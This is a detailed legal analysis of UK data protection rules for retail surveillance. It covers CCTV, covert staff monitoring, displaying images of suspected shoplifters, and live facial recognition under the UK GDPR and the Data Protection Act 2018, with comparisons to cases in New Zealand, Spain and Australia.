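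The ICO accepts cameras in toilets and changing rooms only in the most exceptional circumstances, to deal with very serious concerns. Ordinary shoplifting is unlikely to qualify. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* gives the example of an employer who wants to stop thefts from a staff changing room. Filming inside would be unfair, so the employer puts a camera outside the door, with signs, and stops using it when the investigation ends. A shop that loses clothes from its fitting rooms could do the same, filming what customers carry in and out without filming them undress.

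Security guards increasingly wear cameras, which get closer to people than ceiling cameras and often record sound. The ICO's *Additional considerations for technologies other than CCTV* calls for a DPIA before a business uses them and strong justification for continuous recording. A guard may reasonably switch on the camera when someone becomes aggressive, but not when a customer asks for directions. The guard should announce the recording, or the device should show a sign or light. Some models constantly hold the last few seconds in memory and save them when the guard presses record, so the shop has to check that this does not record too much. The ICO prefers models with separate controls for sound and video.

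### Filming staff

In October 2023 the regulator published guidance on monitoring workers and reported that 70% of the public would find monitoring by an employer intrusive (ICO, 2023). Consent is rarely a suitable ground for monitoring, because workers may feel unable to refuse. An employer should consult staff or their union before installing cameras and tell them what it will record and why.

The ICO expects employers to concentrate cameras on areas of particular risk where people expect little privacy. A camera on the till or the stockroom door is therefore easier to justify than one in the staff rest area. Continuous filming of particular workers is rarely justifiable, according to the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*.

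An employer may film staff secretly only in exceptional circumstances. Senior management should authorise the filming, and the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The employer should have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and reason to think that telling staff would undermine the investigation. The filming should target the suspected wrongdoing, run for the shortest possible fixed period and stay out of toilets and changing rooms. The employer should then destroy unrelated material, unless it reveals something that no employer could reasonably ignore.

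These conditions resemble the factors in *López Ribalda* but are stricter about how long filming can last. The supermarket in that case had set no end date for its hidden filming, yet the Grand Chamber found that Spain had not breached Article 8. A UK employer that set no end date would depart from the ICO's guidance and could face a data protection complaint, even if the worker had no remedy under Article 8.

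### A notice behind the counter

Small retailers often want to warn staff about a particular person. On 3 July 2026 the ICO published new guidance for them, after consulting the British Retail Consortium, the Federation of Small Businesses and the National Business Crime Centre. The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) acknowledges that some retailers felt data protection law was not on their side. The guidance comes with checklists and template documents for owners who have no legal department.

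The ICO's *Using personal information to protect your business from crime* uses as its main example a shop run by Ruth, where a customer becomes violent towards a cashier. Ruth records what happened and the risk that the person poses. She puts up a notice behind the counter, where customers cannot see it, to tell staff that she has barred the person and whom to contact if they come back. It has a single still image and, if Ruth has them, a name and description. Only cashiers and security staff see the notice, and Ruth makes sure they know not to share it outside the business. She sets a date, such as three months ahead, to update it or take it down.

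Three months is an example from a case involving violence, not a legal limit. A shop might find it harder to justify the same notice for someone it suspects of taking a chocolate bar. If the suspect is a child, the shop needs a compelling reason to share their information.

The ICO thinks the crime condition is the likely ground for a notice like Ruth's. The shop needs a further condition for criminal offence data, a DPIA and an appropriate policy document covering its safeguards and deletion periods. This is a lot of paperwork for one picture, but templates reduce it and the shop can reuse much of it. A shop that only passes footage to the police does not need a DPIA or a policy document to do so.

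### Posters in windows and pictures online

The ICO takes a much less favourable view of showing pictures of suspects to the public. Mathieson (2023), an ICO director, advised in *How data protection law can help retailers tackle shoplifting* that putting pictures in shop windows or on lampposts "may not be appropriate", because they reach people with no authority to act on them. She had similar doubts about open social media groups and about staff-room displays that every employee could see. Ruth's notice is consistent with this advice because only the staff who need the information see it.

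The advice attracted little political attention until August 2025, when it became part of a wider argument about shoplifting. Katie Lam, a Conservative shadow minister, said a constituent had given the police CCTV footage, card details and number plates, and that the only result was a visit telling him to take down his pictures of thieves "because of GDPR". McDonald (2025), in *Britons urged NOT to share photos of shoplifters*, reported for GB News that Richard Tice, deputy leader of Reform UK, wanted the public to see photographs of people with a record of stealing. Tice accused those who backed the ICO's advice of siding with criminals.

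The Labour MP Alex Davies-Jones also sympathised with shopkeepers. When the BBC asked whether they were right to display photographs, she said that shoplifting had "got out of hand" and that shopkeepers in her constituency shared information about prolific offenders. Asian Trader's *Debate heats over retailers' 'name and shame' tactics for shoplifters* presented her comments as support for the shopkeepers, but those it quoted did not directly endorse public posters.

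Much of the coverage also mentioned a sign in a Wrexham clothes shop that blamed "scumbags" for its locked cabinets. The wording quoted in BBC News' *Shopkeeper defends 'scum bag' shoplifter signs* identified nobody, so it did not raise the same data protection question as a suspect's photograph. The owner said a police officer had visited and asked him to remove the sign, but North Wales Police denied that the visit took place, Nation.Cymru reported.

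Some retailers who publish pictures say it works. Susan Connolly, who runs four SPAR shops in Wiltshire, recovered the cost of stolen goods after posting CCTV images on Facebook. Another retailer, Richard Whittall, told Convenience Store that he put pictures in the shop window to ask who people were, not to accuse them. Leyla Hannbeck, who heads a trade body for independent pharmacies, argued that shops should be free to publish images "in light of police inaction", according to Asian Trader's *Data protection rules pulling back retailers from 'shaming' shoplifters*.

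Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, called the ICO's intervention reasonable. He warned in Security Magazine's *UK Warns That Sharing Shoplifters' Photos May Violate GDPR* (2025) that innocent people could suffer irreparable damage to their reputations. A shop cannot recall a picture once others have copied it, even if the shop later finds that the customer had paid.

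The retailers' complaint about the police is relevant to necessity, because reporting a thief is a poor alternative to a poster if nobody investigates. But it mainly justifies warning people who can act, such as cashiers and guards. The case for Whittall's use is stronger, because a shop that does not know a suspect's name may need to show the picture to more people to find it out. Even then, every passer-by who sees the picture will learn that the shop wants to speak to that person, and many will assume the reason is theft.

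On 11 August 2025 the ICO added a note to its 2023 advice, saying that the advice set no "strict requirements" and that retailers should consider the privacy implications before publishing images. The July 2026 guidance is firmer. Under that guidance, public notices are unlikely to be justifiable, and shops cannot post suspects' images on social media. The ICO recommends going to the police, briefing staff privately or using a local business crime reduction partnership instead.

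## Finding a legal ground for scanning faces

A shop that adds face matching to its cameras still needs a ground under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, as it does for ordinary CCTV. It also needs a condition under Article 9, because the templates are special category data, and a further condition under Article 10 for the allegations attached to its watchlist. Without an Article 9 condition the shop cannot scan at all, however good its reasons, and the regulator has no power to authorise the scanning, according to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*

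### Everyone who walks in

Article 9 applies to biometric data that an organisation uses "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". In its 2021 opinion, the ICO concluded that every template the software compares with a watchlist is special category data, whether or not it matches. In *Bridges*, the High Court took the same view of similar wording in the rules for the police. A retailer could argue that Article 9 covers only the people on its watchlist, because it does not want to know who its other customers are and the software discards their templates almost at once, but the ICO rejected that reading.

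This interpretation is convincing because the software can find a listed person only by measuring everyone's face and checking it against the list. A guard who recognises a known thief on a CCTV screen does not measure faces, so the shop needs no Article 9 condition for the guard's work. A shop that uses face matching has to justify scanning thousands of people it does not suspect of anything, and strong evidence against the people on the list is only part of that justification.

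### Why a sign at the door is not consent

Explicit consent is one of ten conditions in Article 9, and often the most suitable one for biometric systems, according to the ICO's *How do we process biometric data lawfully?* The ICO gives the example of a gym that makes a face scan the only way in. Its members have not validly consented, because they cannot refuse without losing access. If members can choose between a face scan and a membership card, those who prefer the scan can give valid consent. In a second version, a gym chain asks members to consent in writing and offers a PIN code to anyone who declines.

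Shoppers do not give explicit consent to facial recognition by walking past a sign about it, even if they have read the sign. Explicit consent requires a clear spoken or written statement, and the ICO does not allow organisations to infer it from what people do. Shoppers who object to being scanned can only go elsewhere, and some shoppers are children who may not understand what they would be agreeing to. A second entrance without a camera would give customers a real choice, but people on the watchlist could use it to avoid being scanned.

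The ICO examined 14 uses and proposed uses of live facial recognition for its 2021 opinion. Some operators cited consent, and others had identified no legal ground. Eight cited legitimate interests for at least some of their processing.

The gym has no other condition to rely on, because Article 9 does not include one for making entry quicker. A shop that wants to prevent crime has an alternative in Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018*.

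### The condition for unlawful acts

Article 9(2)(g) allows an organisation to use special category data where this is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and has a basis in UK law. Schedule 1 provides that basis through 23 conditions, each for a particular purpose. Retailers rely on paragraph 10, which covers unlawful acts. Together with paragraph 5, it sets four requirements for a shop that scans faces:

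1. The scanning is necessary to prevent, investigate or detect an unlawful act.
2. The shop must do it without the person's consent, so as not to prejudice that purpose.
3. The scanning is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.
4. The shop has an appropriate policy document in place when it scans.

Parliament added the word "investigation" with effect from 5 February 2026, so older guides quote only "prevention or detection". The new word gives firmer support to searches such as Tesco's, in which staff try to identify someone after a theft. Those searches must still meet the other three requirements.

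"Necessary" means more than useful but less than indispensable. As under Article 6, the shop must have no reasonable and less intrusive alternative, and the ICO expects it to explain how face matching is likely to be effective against the unlawful act. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Personal data and preventing crime* that the ICO asks small retailers for similar proof in its July 2026 advice. Whether a shop can provide this depends on its crime problem, the alternatives it has tried and how well the system works.

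The requirement about consent is easier to meet. A shop meets it if asking permission would defeat the purpose of the scanning, as it plainly would if a thief could refuse. The scanning need not be secret, so a shop that puts up clear signs can still meet the requirement. The same reasoning covers innocent customers, because the shop cannot tell them apart from people on the list until it has scanned them. Even a register of customers who had opted out would not solve this, since the software would still have to scan their faces to recognise them.

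The policy document can be short, but it must explain how the shop follows the data protection principles when it uses the templates, and how long it is likely to keep them. The shop has to review the document, keep it until six months after the scanning ends and give it to the ICO free of charge on request. It does not have to publish the document, although the ICO considers publication good practice. The shop's records must also name the condition it relies on and its Article 6 ground, and explain any failure to delete data on time.

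Paragraph 5 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 makes an appropriate policy document part of the condition, so a shop that starts scanning without one breaches Article 9 even if it could have met every other requirement. Facewatch and its client shops are separate controllers, so each needs a document for its own processing. The exception for passing data to the police does not cover routine scanning at the door.

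The neighbouring conditions do not suit most shops. Paragraph 14, on fraud, does not require proof of a substantial public interest, but it covers data that organisations share through an anti-fraud body, and most shoplifting and violence is not fraud. Paragraph 18 is for protecting children and adults at risk from harm, which is too narrow a purpose for a system aimed mainly at thieves.

### Civil wrongs and house rules

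Paragraph 10 does not define "unlawful". William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, argued in a March 2026 post on the media law blog Inforrm that the word covers civil wrongs as well as crimes. He noted that the ICO had found some operators using the technology to evict people for breaking the premises' rules, and that some retailers had disclosed processing data on "troublemakers". The police have less freedom because the law limits their use of face matching to law enforcement purposes, such as investigating crime and protecting public security.

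The wording of the Act supports Page on civil wrongs, because Parliament used the narrower word "crime" elsewhere in it, for instance in an exemption from people's data rights where applying them would prejudice an investigation. The ICO explains paragraph 10 in terms of preventing and detecting crime, which is what most shops want to do but is narrower than the statute's wording.

Breaking a house rule, by contrast, does not necessarily break the law. For example, filming in the aisles against a shop's policy is not in itself unlawful. Two other paragraphs in the *Data Protection Act 2018* support this distinction. Paragraph 12 lists "seriously improper conduct" separately from unlawful acts, which suggests that Parliament saw them as different. Paragraph 28 expressly covers breaches of the standards of behaviour that a sports body sets for participants, but no paragraph does the same for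 shops and their customers.

In England and Wales, a shop can generally withdraw a customer's permission to enter, and a customer who then enters anyway commits trespass, a civil wrong. A shop that scans for banned customers can therefore argue that it is preventing an unlawful act, even if it banned them for a trivial reason. If a court accepted that argument, the word "unlawful" would exclude very little. The substantial public interest requirement would then be the main safeguard, and a shop would struggle to meet it for somebody it had barred after an argument about a refund.

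Page would prefer Parliament to limit live facial recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes, whether the police or a supermarket operates it. He accepts that this would affect few retailers, because most already justify their systems on grounds of safety and theft. His proposal would deal with the "troublemakers", but it would not settle whether an ordinary theft is serious enough to justify scanning every customer.

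### Is shoplifting serious enough?

Neither the DPA 2018 nor the UK GDPR defines "substantial public interest". In *What are the substantial public interest conditions?*, the regulator, the ICO, says the interest must be real and of substance, and the organisation must be able to identify specific wider benefits. A shop may also have a commercial motive, but that alone is not enough. The ICO suggests considering how much the benefit helps each person and how many people it helps.

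Preventing an assault on a cashier is a large benefit, even if few people share it, whereas preventing the theft of a packet of razor blades mainly protects the shop's profits. Retailers can argue that persistent theft also raises prices or closes branches, but they would need evidence that face matching reduces theft enough to help the public. Sainsbury's reported a fall in incidents from its trial, but it counted theft and violence together, so the figure does not show how much either fell.

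Big Brother Watch opposes live facial recognition in shops altogether. In July 2022 it complained to the ICO that the Facewatch system used by Southern Co-op, a regional chain, was unlawful. One of its main objections was that the cameras created a biometric profile of every visitor. The ICO accepts part of this argument in its guidance on facial recognition, where it warns that scanning large numbers of people to identify a few may be harder to justify without a realistic public interest.

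The regulator does not share the campaigners' conclusion. After considering Facewatch's system, the ICO (2023) said that innovative ways of helping businesses prevent crime are in the public interest, provided that operators balance the benefits against people's privacy. In April 2025 it told the media that retailers had a legitimate interest in using the technology against crimes such as shoplifting (Biometric Update, *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*). But a legitimate interest is only the first step under Article 6, and paragraph 10 requires a substantial public interest, so neither statement means that every theft passes the paragraph 10 test. The ICO's investigation of Facewatch found breaches, and the company agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences.

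The Dutch data protection authority was stricter. In 2020 it formally warned a supermarket that had used live facial recognition to protect staff and customers and prevent shoplifting, much the same reasons UK chains give. The supermarket scanned everyone who entered and compared them with a database of people it had banned. According to the ICO's opinion, the authority found that no exception to the ban on using biometric data applied. The UK GDPR has the same general ban, but each country makes its own legislation on substantial public interest, so the Dutch warning is a useful comparison but doesn't settle what paragraph 10 means.

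The ICO does not require a UK shop to show a separate public benefit for each scan, as long as the shop's overall purpose is of substantial public interest. The shop can therefore rely on the total harm from repeated theft and violence. But scanning faces and adding people to the watchlist must all be necessary for that purpose. For example, a shop that justifies its system by the danger from violent repeat offenders does not need a facial template of someone who stole a sandwich once.

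On that approach, a shop with good evidence of persistent theft or attacks on staff has a reasonable argument under paragraph 10, but a shop that has lost a few low-value items does not. The test is uncertain in cases between these two, particularly for repeated thefts of cheap goods by someone who has never threatened anybody. A court would give weight to the ICO's guidance but would not be bound by it.

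### Allegations against people on the list

Article 10 has separate rules for data about criminal convictions and offences. Section 11(2) of the DPA 2018 extends them to "the alleged commission of offences", so they apply to a watchlist entry even if nobody has charged the person. The ICO's *What is criminal offence data?* gives the example of a shop manager who suspects an employee of stealing from the till and collects the employee's shift records and CCTV footage, which are criminal offence data even though the allegation is unproven. The ICO considers that unproven allegations may be even more likely than convictions to affect someone unjustifiably.

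An organisation can use such data only if it has official authority or meets a condition in Schedule 1. Retailers generally lack official authority, as Shoosmiths points out, so they usually rely on paragraph 10 again. Paragraph 36 removes the need to show a substantial public interest for this kind of data, but the ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?* makes clear that the requirement remains for special category data.

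Ruth, the shopkeeper in the ICO's example, can put a still image of a violent customer behind the counter without proving a substantial public interest, because she is using criminal offence data but no template. If she loads the same image into face matching software, the resulting template is also special category data, so the full version of paragraph 10 applies. Her evidence against the customer would be the same, but she would also have to justify scanning everybody else.

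A shop's decision to bar someone for breaking a house rule does not usually produce criminal offence data, because it involves no alleged offence. Article 10 therefore gives no extra protection to a person listed only as a "troublemaker", although Article 9 still protects that person's template. A criminal behaviour order that bans someone from a shopping street does produce criminal offence data, because Article 10 also covers "related security measures" and the ICO includes these orders among its examples. A civil injunction does too if breaching it carries a criminal penalty.

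An ordinary customer's scan does not involve criminal offence data unless the system produces a false match, which links the customer's face to someone else's alleged theft. A shop should treat the record of that match as criminal offence data too, because it presents the customer as a suspect until somebody corrects it.

### What the 2025 ground changes

Retailers can now use the recognised legitimate interest in preventing crime as their Article 6 ground for face matching, which requires no weighing of interests. This ground does not replace paragraph 10, because the ICO requires organisations that use it for special category data to meet an Article 9 condition as well. Law firm Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026) dates the final guidance on the new ground to 23 March 2026. The ICO's guidance on biometric data still lists only the six older Article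 6 grounds, so retailers need to read both.

The 2025 Act weakens any argument by a retailer that Parliament settled the public interest question when it put crime prevention on the list of recognised interests. Parliament used the Act to add "investigation" to paragraph 10 but left the substantial public interest requirement in place, though it could have relaxed the rule for biometric data.

The new ground therefore saves a shop less work for face matching than for ordinary CCTV, because paragraph 10 still requires the shop to show that the scanning is targeted, proportionate and of substantial public benefit. The new ground also covers only "crime", not every unlawful act. A shop that scans for people it has barred over a purely civil dispute would have to rely on ordinary legitimate interests and weigh its own interests against theirs.

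### One system, three people

Suppose a supermarket scans everyone at its entrance. The supermarket has a policy document, and its watchlist contains people whom staff have recorded stealing repeatedly or attacking colleagues. The camera scans a shopper with no history at the store, a man on the watchlist and a ten-year-old girl who is not on it.

The girl's presence does not require a separate legal ground, but it makes the scanning harder to justify. Article 6 mentions children when it describes the interests that can override an organisation's own. The recognised legitimate interest ground is also available for children's data, although the ICO's *When can we use recognised legitimate interest?* emphasises that children merit specific protection because they may not understand the risks. If many children use the store, for example because it is next to a school, the supermarket needs to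 consider them specifically when deciding whether scanning is necessary and how to explain it.

| | Ordinary shopper | Man on the watchlist | Ten-year-old girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 6: ground for using personal data** | Legitimate interests, weighed against those of someone the shop does not suspect; or the recognised legitimate interest in preventing crime | The same two grounds; evidence of repeated theft or violence strengthens the shop's case | The same two grounds; her interests carry extra weight under legitimate interests, and she merits specific protection under either |
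| **Article 9: condition for using the template** | Paragraph 10 in full, even if the software deletes the template in under a second | Paragraph 10 in full, for both the stored template and each new scan | Paragraph 10 in full; neither she nor her parent consents by walking in |
| **Article 10: condition for using offence data** | None needed, unless a false match links the shopper to an alleged offence | Paragraph 10 for the allegation, without the substantial public interest test because of paragraph 36 | None needed, unless a false match links her to an alleged offence |

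## Showing that face scanning is necessary and proportionate

A retailer that has found a legal condition for face matching must still show that it needs the technology and that the benefit justifies scanning every customer. The ICO explained how it judges this in its 2021 opinion on live facial recognition in public places. By then it had finished six investigations into planned or actual uses and found that operators often gave too little thought to necessity and proportionality. All the organisations it investigated had stopped using the technology.

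### What "necessary" means

The ICO reads "necessary" as more than useful but less than indispensable. It takes this reading from *Goldsmith International Business School* (2014), an Upper Tribunal decision whose approach the Court of Appeal endorsed in *Cooper v National Crime Agency* (2019). A shop cannot justify facial recognition merely because it is available, saves money or comes with a supplier's service. Facial recognition may not be necessary if it is only slightly more effective than a measure that uses no biometric data.

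A shop therefore has to prove that scanning works and that nothing less intrusive would work about as well. To prove that scanning works, it must show that alerts let staff do something they could not otherwise do, and that this helps to achieve the shop's aim. Alerts achieve very little if no one is free to respond to them. The ICO's examples of less intrusive alternatives include ordinary CCTV, security staff, electronic tags on expensive goods and controls on who can enter. The shop must consider such measures and have adequate reasons for rejecting them.

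A shop can make the necessity test too easy by defining its aim narrowly. In its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island says its stores had tried extra security, staff training, better layouts and fog cannons, among other measures. The group also considered weapon detectors and cameras that track suspicious behaviour. It rejected all of these as substitutes for facial recognition because none could identify previous offenders before they offended again. This reasoning is nearly circular, because identifying people is what facial recognition does. The ICO asks whether another measure could achieve the same or a similar outcome, so a UK shop worried about assaults should compare measures by how many assaults each prevents.

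### The effect on everyone scanned

Even an effective system can be disproportionate. The ICO draws on the *Bank Mellat* test that courts use under Article 8, and asks whether the shop's aim is important enough and whether the shop has struck a fair balance. It contrasts petty crime and small cost savings with major threats to public safety. The shop must weigh its aim against the biometric data it takes from everyone who comes in, their lack of choice, and any harm that follows, such as removal from the shop, a report to the police or public embarrassment.

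Some of these effects fall on people who never cause an alert. A customer who objects to scanning may have to go without the service, which is a minor inconvenience if there are other grocers nearby but a serious one in a village with a single shop. The ICO also lists the risk that people will feel less free to express themselves or gather in public, although in 2021 it had found no settled evidence of this effect on communities. Shops must consider separately how scanning affects children and vulnerable adults, who may be less able to use their rights.

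The ICO concluded that there is a "high bar" for collecting biometric data automatically and indiscriminately in public places, but it did not rule out that shops could meet it. A shop is more likely to do so if it runs the system for the shortest effective time, covers the smallest practical area and scans as few people as possible. Running a camera from opening to closing, all year, is hard to justify as the shortest effective time unless the shop's problem is also constant.

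The ICO reserved the right to revise the opinion, and parts of it are out of date. It describes paragraph 10 as it stood before Parliament added "investigation", and it predates the recognised legitimate interest ground. The test of necessity is the same in substance, even under the new ground. The opinion requires a similar assessment of benefits and risks whichever Article 6 ground a retailer uses, so a retailer cannot avoid the question of balance by choosing a different one.

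### The impact assessment, step by step

The shop records its answers in its DPIA, which it must finish before the scanning starts. The ICO expects the work to begin before the shop has decided whether to use the system at all. An annex to the opinion goes through the stages:

1. **Decide whether the law requires a DPIA.** It almost always does, because the shop will be using biometric data and monitoring a place open to the public. A small shop that thinks it is exempt has to record why, with evidence such as its customer numbers and the area the cameras cover.
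2. **Describe the processing.** The description must follow the data from the camera to deletion. The shop needs the supplier's technical documents, a plan of the cameras, the periods for which it keeps each kind of data, and a statement of the benefits it expects for itself and for the public.
3. **Consult.** The ICO thinks most operators can ask the people affected in some form, for example through market research or by approaching consumer and campaign groups. A shop that decides not to consult must record its reason, and one that goes ahead despite clear objections must explain why.
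4. **Test necessity and proportionality.** This calls for an incident log, the results of other measures and a realistic estimate of what would happen without the system. The log should show how many incidents involve people who come back, because the software can recognise only those already on its watchlist.
5. **Assess the risks.** The shop considers how likely and how serious each harm is, including for children and for groups whose faces the software may recognise less reliably. A widespread but minor harm can amount to a high risk, and so can a significant possibility of a very serious one.
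6. **Reduce the risks.** Measures include a higher matching threshold, human checks, clear signs and a way to complain. The shop should ask the supplier for the system's precision, the share of its matches that are correct, and its recall, the share of listed people it recognises when they come in. The law sets no minimum for either, so the shop must set and justify its own.
7. **Decide.** The shop weighs the benefits against the remaining risks and records any advice from its data protection officer. If a high risk remains that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before switching the system on.

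A supplier can provide much of the technical evidence, but the ICO holds the shop responsible for checking it. A supplier's standard DPIA cannot show how often people have attacked staff in a particular branch, or whether a guard on the door helped. The shop should also revise the assessment when it learns something new, such as a high rate of false matches or a fall in crime that makes the system harder to justify.

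### How well the systems work

No UK retailer appears to have published a trial comparing shops that use live facial recognition with similar shops that do not. In *Purpose in action*, Sainsbury's reported the 46% fall in incidents and said that 92% of offenders did not return to its two trial stores. By July 2026 the company put that figure at 90%, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026).

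Those results are encouraging for Sainsbury's, but they do not establish how much of the improvement the system caused. Recorded shoplifting was also falling nationally, and the stores may have had more guards or more attentive staff during the trial. If the company chose stores with unusually high crime, some fall was likely anyway. The figure for people who did not return may also be too high if it comes from the system's own alerts, because people who returned with covered faces, or whom the software missed, would be counted as having stayed away.

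Facewatch's alert totals count recognitions, not crimes prevented. A rising total could mean that more shops have joined, that the watchlist has grown, or that more offenders are coming back, which would suggest that the system was failing to deter them.

The New Zealand evidence is better. The country's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended that Foodstuffs North Island hold a trial, and he monitored it, according to his office's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The analytics firm Scarlatti evaluated it for the company and estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or around 100 incidents of assault, abuse and disorder. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* quotes Scarlatti's director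 as attributing about half of the reduction to staff approaching people and the rest to offenders staying away. Scarlatti also counted nine people whom staff approached by mistake.

The trial was meant to compare these supermarkets with others that did not have the system, but the comparison weakened as the trial went on. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, drawing on the commissioner's full report, shows that the other stores lost enthusiasm and reported less regularly. The evaluation became a non-randomised comparison of how outcomes changed over time. The company's estimate of incidents avoided has also changed. It was 130 in the early results, reported in Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island's Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing Success*, then around 100 in the final evaluation and about 115 in the company's 2026 assessment.

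Sagen concludes that the trial failed to show that facial recognition was necessary. The weaker data make the 16% figure less certain, but they do not show that the system had no effect. Her stronger point is that the trial produced no evidence on whether a less intrusive measure would have worked as well. To test this, the company would have had to use facial recognition in some stores and another measure, such as an extra guard, in others.

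Webster accepted that the technology had made a clear difference, particularly to violence. Interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* quotes his report as finding physical violence in 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial and one of 48 in the second. These numbers are small, and the comparison is between two periods rather than two groups of stores, so the absence of a few violent people could explain much of the change.

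Foodstuffs North Island has since published its evaluator's estimates that, from the start of the trial to early July 2026, serious harmful behaviour was reduced by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%, with about 369 serious incidents avoided. An effect of this size is plausible for a tool that recognises only known people. Repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded incidents in the stores with the system between 2023 and 2025, so even a perfect watchlist would have missed many incidents.

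The 25 supermarkets made almost 226 million face scans to achieve the original reduction, which is roughly two million scans for each serious incident avoided. The total includes repeated scans of the same people, and the system deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute. Whether the reduction justifies this much scanning is a matter of judgement. In a national survey of more than 1,000 adults that Scarlatti's director cited, 79% accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. But according to Sagen, the commissioner's report also recorded that most people preferred more security staff in principle. That preference is directly relevant to whether a less intrusive measure was available.

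### Whether theft moves next door

None of these figures shows whether offenders stopped stealing or went to another shop, such as a supermarket near the Sainsbury's in Sydenham. Sainsbury's then extended the technology to five more London stores, partly to learn how it works when several stores in one area use it. This could reveal movement between its own branches, but Sainsbury's would need other retailers' records to detect moves to their shops.

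Displacement could also distort the New Zealand estimate. If offenders moved from the trial supermarkets to the comparison supermarkets, crime would have fallen in the first group and risen in the second, so the difference between them would have exaggerated the benefit.

A shop can reasonably treat the safety of its own staff as a benefit even if an offender goes elsewhere. But a retailer that relies on paragraph 10 has to show a substantial public interest, and moving a theft from one shop to another does little for the public. Figures from neighbouring shops or the police would help the retailer make its case. As more shops install the technology, offenders may run out of places to go, which would strengthen the evidence of benefit. Customers who object would also have fewer places to shop without being scanned.

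### What made the New Zealand trial acceptable

Webster found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high, because the system collected every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists these safeguards. The watchlists covered seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence, and excluded anyone under 18 or thought to be vulnerable. Stores did not share their watchlists with one another, and two trained staff members had to verify each match.

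Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* quotes the commissioner's office as saying the result was "not a green light" for other retailers. A UK chain can cite the trial as evidence that the technology may reduce violence, but it cannot rely on the finding on proportionality unless it adopts similar limits. Facewatch's shared national watchlist is an obvious difference. Sharing might prevent more offences, since a shop could recognise someone who had never offended there, but it also extends the consequences of one shop's report to many other shops.

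### Two shops with different answers

The same test can lead to opposite results in two neighbouring shops. In this invented example, the first is a convenience store that stays open late. Customers have assaulted its staff nine times in a year, and three people it had already barred committed six of the assaults. The second is a gift shop that loses about £60 of goods a week in small thefts, which staff usually discover only when they count the stock.

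| | Convenience store | Gift shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Importance of the aim** | Preventing injury to staff | Mainly preventing a modest financial loss |
| **Likely effectiveness** | Could warn staff about the three people who keep returning, but not about a first-time attacker | Very limited, because staff rarely know whom to put on a watchlist |
| **Less intrusive measures** | An evening guard, a panic alarm and photographs behind the counter have not stopped the assaults | The owner has not tried tags, a locked cabinet or moving small items near the till |
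| **People scanned** | Everyone, but only during the evening hours when the assaults happen | Everyone, throughout the day |
| **Probable result** | A reasonable case, if the DPIA contains the evidence | Scanning is not necessary |

The gift shop's case for face scanning fails before the question of balance arises. Identifying one persistent thief would strengthen the case only a little, because staff could learn to recognise one person from a notice like Ruth's.

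The convenience store faces the same objection, since three faces are not many to remember. It needs to show why the photographs failed, for example because new staff did not recognise the men in time or the shop was too busy. A short watchlist makes scanning easier to justify to the people on it. A longer one would strengthen the case for software, but each new entry would be harder to justify.

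The store's case would also be weaker if nine different strangers had committed the nine assaults. The harm to staff would be just as serious, but the system could not have recognised any of the attackers from an earlier assault. If the store is next to a school, switching the cameras on only in the evening would keep most pupils out of the scans, and the owner should record that as a reason for limiting the hours.

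### Why Mercadona lost and Bunnings largely won

In July 2021, Spain's data protection agency fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €3.15 million, reduced to €2.52 million because the company paid early. Mercadona had scanned everyone who entered some of its stores in order to find people whom the courts had barred from them. Its watchlist was based on court orders, which are firmer grounds than the staff reports used for most UK watchlists.

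The agency still found that no exception to the Article 9 ban applied. Mercadona could not rely on substantial public interest because Spain's private security law did not authorise this use of face matching with the safeguards the GDPR requires. The agency also considered it disproportionate to scan every customer to find a few people. Earlier that year, a Barcelona court had refused to let Mercadona use the technology against two convicted thieves, partly because it would protect the company's private interests rather than the public's.

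The first reason has less force in the UK because Parliament has enacted paragraph 10. The second rests on principles of necessity and proportionality that are also in the UK GDPR. A shopper could fairly rely on that reason in the UK, though a UK court would not have to follow the Spanish agency.

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings had more success defending its use of facial recognition, which it ran in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021 to look for people it considered high-risk. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Australia's privacy commissioner found in 2024 that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act, partly because the scanning went beyond the minimum reasonably required to deal with organised theft and threatening situations. On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned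 the central finding and held that Bunnings could collect the data without consent.

Bunnings had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. The tribunal kept the commissioner's framework for deciding such cases but viewed the facts differently, and LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* cautions against treating the result as an endorsement of the technology. LSJ's reading is more convincing than Monash's warning of a free-for-all, because a retailer without similar evidence would still fail to justify face scanning.

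The wording of Australian law also helped Bunnings. Bright Law's *Case note* identifies section 16A of the Privacy Act as the deciding provision. Its exception applies if an organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity and "reasonably believes" that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action. UK law requires the scanning to be necessary in fact, not just in the shop's reasonable belief, and paragraph 10 also requires a substantial public interest. A UK retailer with Bunnings' evidence would have a good argument on both points, but it would have to prove more than Bunnings did.

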